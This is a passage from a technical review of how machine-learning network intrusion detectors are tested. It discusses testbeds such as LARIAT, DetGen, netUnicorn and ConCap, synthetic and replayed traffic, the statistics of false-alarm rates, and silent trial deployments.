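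The scores don't show how well DeepCASE would work in practice, because the researchers copied some of the test attacks into the training data. They did this in every version, so the comparison between versions is more reliable. The imbalance between alert types changed along with the imbalance between labels, and may explain part of the effect.

This evidence supports a moderately higher alarm limit when the extra alerts resemble ones that analysts have already judged many times. It gives less support to adding a new learned detector with a high false-alarm rate, because the triage software would have no past decisions on that detector's alerts. Analysts could check the software by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it closes, but attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be large. At Sophos, the 61% reduction corresponds to about 1.9 million alerts. If analysts reviewed 10,000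 of those and found no attack, the upper 95% confidence limit would still be nearly 570 attack alerts among the rest.

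## Building a test network that matches the intended deployment

Security centre staff know roughly how many false alarms they can handle in a day. To predict whether a detector will stay within that limit and still catch attacks, an evaluator needs traffic like that of the network where it will be used, and a reliable record of which traffic is malicious. Traffic from a working network seldom comes with such a record. Test networks provide one, but their traffic seldom resembles that of the intended network. Since 2001, designers have made test networks easier to adapt, label and rerun, and a few have compared the results with real traffic.

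### Adjustable traffic profiles

The DARPA testbed of 1998 and 1999 imitated one Air Force base. In 2001 Lincoln Laboratory described its successor, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed (LARIAT), which other groups could install in their own laboratories. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, explains how a test runs. The user chooses a profile, which sets the expected number of new sessions of each kind, such as web browsing or file transfer, for each 15-minute period of the day. Two generator machines write a script for each session and run it. Together they imitate 26 machines inside the simulated site and 56 outside it. A separate machine imitates more than 2,500 outside web servers, using pages copied from real websites. The user can change the traffic rate and the mix of services, add real machines, and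 schedule scripted attacks.

The labels come from the attack schedule, but a scheduled attack can fail, as some did in 1999. After each attack, LARIAT runs a script that searches the attacker's logs and the victim machine for evidence of success. Another script undoes the attack's changes so that every run starts from the same state. The attacker can share a source address with benign traffic, so the address alone no longer identifies an attack. Other header fields might still identify it, because the attacks come from a separate machine.

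Haines and colleagues report no comparison of LARIAT's traffic with a working network's. Their rule for realism is that background traffic must suit the detection method under test. A detector that ignores ICMP messages doesn't need realistic ones, but one that counts connections to a web server needs requests to arrive at a realistic rate. This rule saves work when the designer has chosen the detector's inputs by hand. A learned detector may use any of 80 flow features, so far more properties of the testbed's traffic have to be realistic.

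### One program per container

An ordinary computer constantly sends traffic that its user did not ask for, such as software updates and advertising. Separating this traffic from the rest afterwards is difficult because port numbers do not reliably identify programs. In *Traffic Generation using Containerization for Machine Learning*, Clausen, Flood and Aspinall (2020) avoided this problem by running each application in its own container, an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system. Their generator, DetGen, captures each container's traffic separately, so it can label every connection with the activity that produced it. DetGen uses the Linux tool NetEm to add the delays, packet loss and reordering of a long-distance link.

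*Controlling Network Traffic Microstructures for Machine-Learning Model Probing* (Clausen, Flood and Aspinall, 2021) describes a way to control six influences on traffic: the task, the software performing it, network congestion, the load on the machine, caching and background activity. These can change flow records a great deal. Under heavy load, a file-transfer client sent about 60% fewer data packets upstream, and caching can eliminate more than 90% of the packets in an exchange. A testbed of idle machines with empty caches would therefore produce different records from a busy office, even if the users did the same things.

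Clausen and colleagues used this control to diagnose errors in a neural network that detects SQL injection from sequences of packets. It detected 96% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and made more errors as the simulated delay increased. They generated two similar attack connections, the second with delayed and reordered packets. The network initially recognised the attack in both, but stopped recognising it in the second when packets were retransmitted. After they removed retransmitted packets from its input, the detection rate rose to 99.1% and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.345%.

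Those rates apply to a mixture of CIC-IDS2017 and DetGen traffic. DetGen also runs programs in isolation, which removes the overlap between activities. Even in CIC-IDS2017, 68% of file-transfer connections had traffic from other activities within the same five seconds. DetGen is more useful for finding why a detector fails than for estimating how often it will fail on a working network.

### Collecting new data after finding a shortcut

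If a detector has learned an artefact, deleting one feature often leaves others that carry the same information. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023) instead change how they collect the data and start again. An experimenter using their platform, netUnicorn, assembles a pipeline from reusable tasks, such as starting a web server, capturing packets or guessing passwords, and assigns it to machines on a campus or in commercial clouds. Each flow's label comes from the pipeline its sender was running.

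They tested the approach on password guessing against an encrypted web service. The training traffic came from small computers around the Santa Barbara campus of the University of California, and the test traffic from three cloud providers. After each round they used Trustee, which imitates a trained model with a small decision tree, to look for shortcuts. The F1 ranges cover four kinds of model:

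| Round | Change in the collection | F1, campus | F1, clouds | Feature at the top of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | Time-to-live |
| 1 | More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | Server's initial TCP window size |
| 2 | New connection for each password; more, and more varied, benign traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average segment size |

In round 0, nearly all the benign machines had the same time-to-live value because the campus network has a flat layout. The models therefore treated flows with other values as attacks. Doubling the data without changing the design did not help, and the cloud scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.57.

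The size of the final improvement is uncertain. The poor cloud scores helped the researchers decide that a feature was a shortcut, so by round 2 the cloud traffic was no longer a fresh test. The last change also slowed the attack by opening a new connection for each guess. Scripts produced the benign traffic both on campus and in the clouds, so the test measures transfer between two testbeds.

The detectors also remained sensitive to the attack tool. When Beltiukov and colleagues replaced Patator, the password guesser used in training, with Hydra, F1 fell to between 0.81 and 0.87, mainly because the models missed attacks. Training on both tools raised it to between 0.91 and 0.96. In a separate example involving an intruder inside a large organisation, they combined generated attacks with benign traffic recorded at the campus border. They wrote that simulating that many users would need a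 more complex set-up than theirs.

### Generated attacks compared with physical machines

*ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) focuses on attacks, so the benign traffic has to come from elsewhere. The user writes a scenario file, usually smaller than a kilobyte, that specifies the attacker's commands, the target's software, the network conditions and the labels. ConCap then starts the attacker and one or more targets in containers, records the traffic at each target and converts it into flow records. It can label all of these records as malicious because the attacker only carries out the attack. The user can vary processing power, memory, bandwidth, delay, packet loss and packet duplication, and can chain several steps, such as guessing a password on one machine and using it to reach a database on another.

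Verkerken and colleagues checked realism more directly than the designers of LARIAT or netUnicorn did. They ran ten network activities, four of them attacks, in ConCap and on two physical computers joined by a switch. Flow counts matched for all ten activities, but packet counts matched for only three. A file transfer took 4,910 packets on the physical machines and 1,675 in ConCap. They found that the data sent was the same and attributed the differences in packet counts to how the machines split data into packets and acknowledge it, which they regard as normal network variation.

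Their repeated runs of SSH password guessing suggest a more systematic difference. The table gives means and standard deviations:

| | Physical machines, 10 runs | ConCap, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flows | 680 ± 0 | 680 ± 0 |
| Packets | 30,935 ± 37 | 26,960 ± 354 |

The gap of nearly 4,000 packets is about 11 times the larger standard deviation. A detector that uses packet counts could therefore learn to recognise ConCap. To see whether this mattered, Verkerken and colleagues trained five kinds of model on benign traffic and SSH password guessing from one environment, then tested them on the same attack from the other:

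| Attack flows in training | Attack flows in the test | Detection rate, corrected CIC-IDS2017 and 2018 | Detection rate, home network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | ConCap | 86–100% | 89–100% |
| ConCap | Original network | 98–100% | at least 99.9% |

The home network had about 50 active devices and real users, and the researchers attacked one of their own laptops on it. A model trained on ConCap's attacks could have learned to recognise containers instead of password guessing, in which case it would have missed the attacks on the laptop. It caught almost all of them. This is good evidence for one tool with its default settings, and the researchers do not claim more than that.

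Another test used attacks on three software flaws catalogued in 2024 to evaluate models trained on all the attacks in the corrected benchmarks. The models detected fewer than 60% of the attack flows in every case, and usually fewer than 25%. ConCap makes such tests with new attacks easy to run, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on the network where the detector will run.

### Recordings, scripts and generative models

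An evaluator can obtain test traffic in four main ways.

| Source | Realism | Labels | Privacy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live capture | Real users, machines and faults | Reliable only for staged attacks | Contains personal data | The week can't be rerun, but a stored recording can be reanalysed |
| Replay of a recording | Real packets, but machines cannot react to new events | Same as in the recording | Same as the recording | High |
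| Simulated users | Real programs doing a limited range of things | Known from the scripts | No personal data | High for actions, lower for exact packets |
| Generative model | Imitates recorded features and adds no new activities | Chosen by the user | Depends on whether the model has memorised records | High with the same settings and random seed |

Replay is useful for testing a passive detector repeatedly. *Malicious Traffic Generator for ML-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, a student thesis, describes a project that began with live attacks and switched to replay because replay was safer and easier to reproduce. A classifier did about as well on the replayed traffic as on the original recordings. However, replay cannot test a detector that blocks connections, because the recorded attack would not change in response. It also preserves any artefacts in the recording.

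Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a generative model, CTGAN, because investigators are often not allowed to train on original evidence. In CTGAN, one neural network generates flow records and another is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. A classifier trained on generated records had an F1 of 0.96 on recorded CIC-IDS2017 flows, compared with 0.97 for one trained on recorded flows. Since CIC-IDS2017 is itself a simulation, this shows only that CTGAN can imitate a testbed. Vela and Pellicer take the differences between the generated and recorded distributions as confirmation that the generated data protects privacy, but a generator can get the overall distribution wrong and still copy individual records.

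Sharing a script avoids most privacy problems, but scripts can go out of date. Verkerken and colleagues could not run DetGen's example scenarios, and its developers confirmed that the code was outdated. ConCap's example uses the "latest" version of its web server and scanning tool, so someone who reruns it in a year may be testing different software. Specifying exact version numbers and archiving the containers would prevent this.

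### What a faithful test requires

A claim about a particular deployment needs a test designed around that deployment. For example, a hospital might want to detect password guessing and infected office computers. Its written deployment scenario would list the kinds of computers and medical devices on the network, the services they use, the attackers it expects, the sensor's position and the number of alarms that staff can investigate. The other requirements for the test network follow from this scenario.

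| Requirement | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A written deployment scenario | Without one, nobody can judge which differences matter | The people who run the network approve it before testing begins |
| Matching benign hosts and services | A few unusual machines can cause most false alarms | Compare the testbed's hosts and services with the network's inventory, including backup servers and scanners |
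| Varied malicious hosts and tools | The detector may recognise one machine or program | Test on attack machines and tools absent from training |
| Attacks while benign work continues | A pause or change in ordinary activity can reveal the attack | Compare benign activity on each host before and during attacks |
| The same sensor position and flow extraction | Both affect addresses, timing and the number of flows | Send known traffic past both sensors and compare the records |
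| Realistic or reweighted base rates | Precision depends on how common attacks are | Recalculate precision for several plausible base rates |
| Enough time for weekly cycles | Backups, maintenance and weekends follow a schedule | Cover several whole weeks and report false alarms by day and hour |
| Separate training and test campaigns | Flows from one campaign are near-copies | Number each campaign and confirm that none appears in both sets |

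A testbed can meet some of these requirements in name only, for example by having the right number of servers but running the same program on all of them. The evaluator could have the attack machines do benign work and ordinary machines launch some of the attacks, so that a machine's identity doesn't reveal whether its traffic is an attack. The sensor's position matters most where many machines share one internet address. If the sensor is outside an office network that shares an address, a detector that counts connections per address counts the whole office's together, while a sensor inside the network sees each machine separately.

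Varying the malicious hosts includes varying the malware's settings. Celik, McDaniel and Bowen (2018), in *Malware modeling and experimentation through parameterized behavior*, built a botnet for the CyberVAN testbed and found that a single setting in a configuration file could change the botnet's behaviour. Bots may differ in how often they contact their controller, which ports they use and how they spread, but most experiments the researchers reviewed used one fixed configuration. They recommend changing the settings systematically and measuring the effect on detection. They also warn that mismatched timing between malware and benign recordings can result in few or no false alarms.

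Researchers need to plan separate attack campaigns before recording traffic. Campos needed at least two campaigns of each attack type, one for training and one for testing. That ruled out a popular set of standardised flow records, which combined all flows in one file without preserving the time boundaries. Rescaling features can also leak information from later traffic. El Mahdaouy and colleagues advise calculating the averages and ranges for rescaling only from earlier traffic, as a deployed detector would have to.

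The number of independent campaigns limits how precisely a test can measure the detection rate, and even ten thousand flows from one campaign can't replace additional campaigns. If the detector catches all of 20 independent campaigns, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% (the lower 95% confidence limit). Showing that the rate is above 95% takes 59 campaigns without a miss.

### Comparing the testbed with real traffic

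To validate the test network's benign traffic, the evaluator needs to compare it with traffic recorded at the hospital using the same sensor and flow software. If privacy rules prevent the hospital from releasing the recording, it can run the comparison itself and share only the results.

The simplest way to compare generated and recorded flows is one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Vela and Pellicer's generated flows had an average distance of 0.38, which might mean that 70% of recorded flows fall below some value but only 32% of generated ones do. A classifier trained on the generated flows worked almost as well as one trained on recorded flows, so a poor match on single features does not rule out useful training data.

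A testbed can mislead even if the distribution of each traffic feature perfectly matches the intended network's. Suppose half the hospital's flows are short and carry little data, and the other half are long and carry a lot. In the testbed, half are short and carry a lot, and half are long and carry little. Duration and size each have the same distribution in both networks, but a detector that flags large, rapid transfers would flag half the testbed's flows and none of the hospital's. The order of events can also be wrong even when each flow is realistic on its own. If the evaluator shuffled the start times and source addresses, each record would keep its duration and size, but a run of failed logins from one machine would disappear.

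A stricter test is to train a classifier to tell testbed traffic from real traffic:

1. Take equal numbers of benign flows, or of summaries per host and hour, from the two networks, and remove addresses and dates.
2. Train the classifier on some hosts and days and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising particular machines.
3. Calculate the AUC, which will be near 0.5 if the classifier can't distinguish the two sources.
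4. Repeat the procedure with two different weeks of real traffic, because real traffic also changes.
5. If the testbed is much easier to recognise than another real week, find out which features the classifier used and correct their causes.

An AUC of 0.70 would be reassuring if comparing two real weeks gave 0.68, but not if it gave 0.52. A high AUC is not always a serious problem, since the detector may ignore the difference. For example, ConCap's packet counts would probably distinguish its traffic from real traffic, yet most of the detectors worked on its attacks.

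A low AUC is weaker evidence of a realistic testbed than it appears, because leaving out a rare activity hardly raises it. If the testbed lacks an activity that makes up a share s of real flows and is otherwise perfect, even the best classifier for telling testbed flows from real ones reaches an AUC of only 0.5 + s/2. In the earlier example of a network with 1,000 machines, five unusual machines produced 0.5% of the benign flows and 99% of the false alarms. If an otherwise perfect testbed left out those five machines, the best classifier's AUC would be 0.5025.

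The evaluator should therefore also run several detectors on benign traffic from both networks and compare their false-alarm rates for each type of host, along with the causes of the alarms. If a detector raises ten times as many false alarms at the hospital as in the testbed, the testbed can't support a claim about false alarms at the hospital, however similar the flows look. The published tests of the four generators do not include this comparison for a large organisation's benign traffic.

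### How many benign flows are enough?

Suppose the hospital's network carries 50 million benign flows a day and its staff can investigate 20 false alarms. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is:

20 / 50,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

Suppose also that the detector raises no false alarms in a test on n independent benign flows. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁷, the evaluator needs enough flows to make that probability at most 5% when p = 4 × 10⁻⁷:

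n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p ≈ 7.5 million

A good detector can easily fail this test. One that would raise only five false alarms a day at the hospital has a 53% chance of raising at least one in 7.5 million flows, which is enough to fail. An evaluator who plans to allow up to three false alarms needs about 19.4 million flows, and the same detector passes that test 87% of the time.

Flows are not independent, however. One run of a backup program may create a hundred similar flows, and a detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Suppose flows come in groups of m = 100, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between errors in the same group. Survey statisticians multiply the sample size by a factor called the design effect:

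1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

The test without false alarms then needs about 82 million flows. This figure is approximate because the formula was designed for the variance of an average, not a count of zero.

The hospital's network carries 82 million flows in less than two days, but a two-day recording would not be enough because all the flows from one week share the same staff rota, software versions and faults. If we ignore the smaller groups and suppose that errors within a week have a correlation ρ of only one in a million, n flows from that week are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent flows. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or one million. No amount of traffic from a single week could therefore reach the required 7.5 million, and the evaluator would need at least eight weeks. The correlation in this example is invented, and an evaluator can't estimate the real one without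 comparing several weeks.

The hospital needs evidence only about its own network, but a vendor selling one trained model to many hospitals has to test it at a random sample of them. If the detector stays within its alarm limit at all ten hospitals in a random sample, it could still exceed the limit at up to 26% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. If the vendor tests only one randomly chosen hospital and the detector stays within the limit, that upper bound is 95% of hospitals.

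Running a testbed for longer produces more flows from the same scripts. If a detector raised no false alarms on 82 million of these flows, that would show that it tolerates the scripted activities, but not how it would respond to traffic from a medical scanner that the designers left out.

### Does research need a real network?

Sommer and Paxson regarded traffic from large working networks as the best test data. Verkerken and colleagues agree that anyone deploying a detector has to test it on the network it will monitor, but they argue that a research paper can make a significant contribution without aiming at deployment. In support, they cite *SoK* (Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider, 2023). The two papers share an author, Giovanni Apruzzese, so their views are not fully independent.

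In their 2023 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues observe that practitioners remain sceptical of research on learned detectors. They attribute this to researchers trying to outperform earlier methods while overlooking what deployment would involve. They propose a "pragmatic assessment", which measures the factors that determine a detector's value in operation. One of these is hardware. At the hospital, for example, a detector has to process an average of 580 flows a second, and more at busy times. Their assessment covered hundreds of configurations, several kinds of attacker and four hardware platforms, and they checked their claims in a study with security practitioners.

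These positions concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Clausen and colleagues didn't need a hospital's network to show that retransmitted packets confused a neural network. A researcher comparing two training methods can also use a testbed, provided that it doesn't favour one of them. But estimating how many false alarms the hospital will get requires the hospital's traffic. A paper that calls its detector ready for deployment after testing it only on a benchmark makes the same kind of claim without the evidence. Sommer and Paxson's demand is hardest on academic researchers, who often can't get access to a working network. They can reasonably use a testbed instead if they state its scenario and draw modest conclusions.

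### Silent trial deployment

Before relying on a detector, an organisation can run it silently on a copy of the live traffic. The detector records its alerts but doesn't block anything or send alerts to the staff on duty. Separate investigators examine the alerts later. The trial uses the hosts, services and sensor of the intended deployment, and includes unusual activity that nobody thought to simulate. The organisation should freeze the model and threshold before the trial. If it adjusts either during the trial, only the traffic after the last adjustment counts as a test.

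A silent trial gives a direct count of alerts per day. With enough investigation, it also gives their precision, though some alerts will remain unexplained. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which attacks the detector missed, or whether any occurred. The NCSA computing centre had about one successful attack every five months. At that rate, a three-month trial has a 55% chance of containing none, in which case a detector that never raised an alarm would appear to perform very well.

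Because attacks are so rare, staging some during the trial is a better way to estimate how often the detector misses them than inspecting a random sample of the traffic without alerts. If one flow in a million is a missed attack, an investigator would have to check about three million flows to have a 95% chance of finding one. In a staged test, testers attack machines set aside for the purpose, at times unknown to the investigators, using several tools and running some attacks slowly. This measures how often the detector catches those attacks amid the hospital's real background traffic. It doesn't measure how well the detector would catch attacks that use other methods, and some medical devices may be too fragile to include.

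The organisation can also compare the detector's alerts with attacks found in other ways, such as through user reports or software on individual computers. Suppose the detector finds six attacks and the other sources find eight, with four in common. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is 6 × 8 / 4 = 12, so both missed an estimated two attacks. The searches are rarely independent, because a quiet attack is hard to notice by any method, so the true total is probably higher. At NCSA, network alerts led to the discovery of seven of the 11 known successful attacks. Their detection rate was at most 64%, because any undiscovered attacks would lower it.
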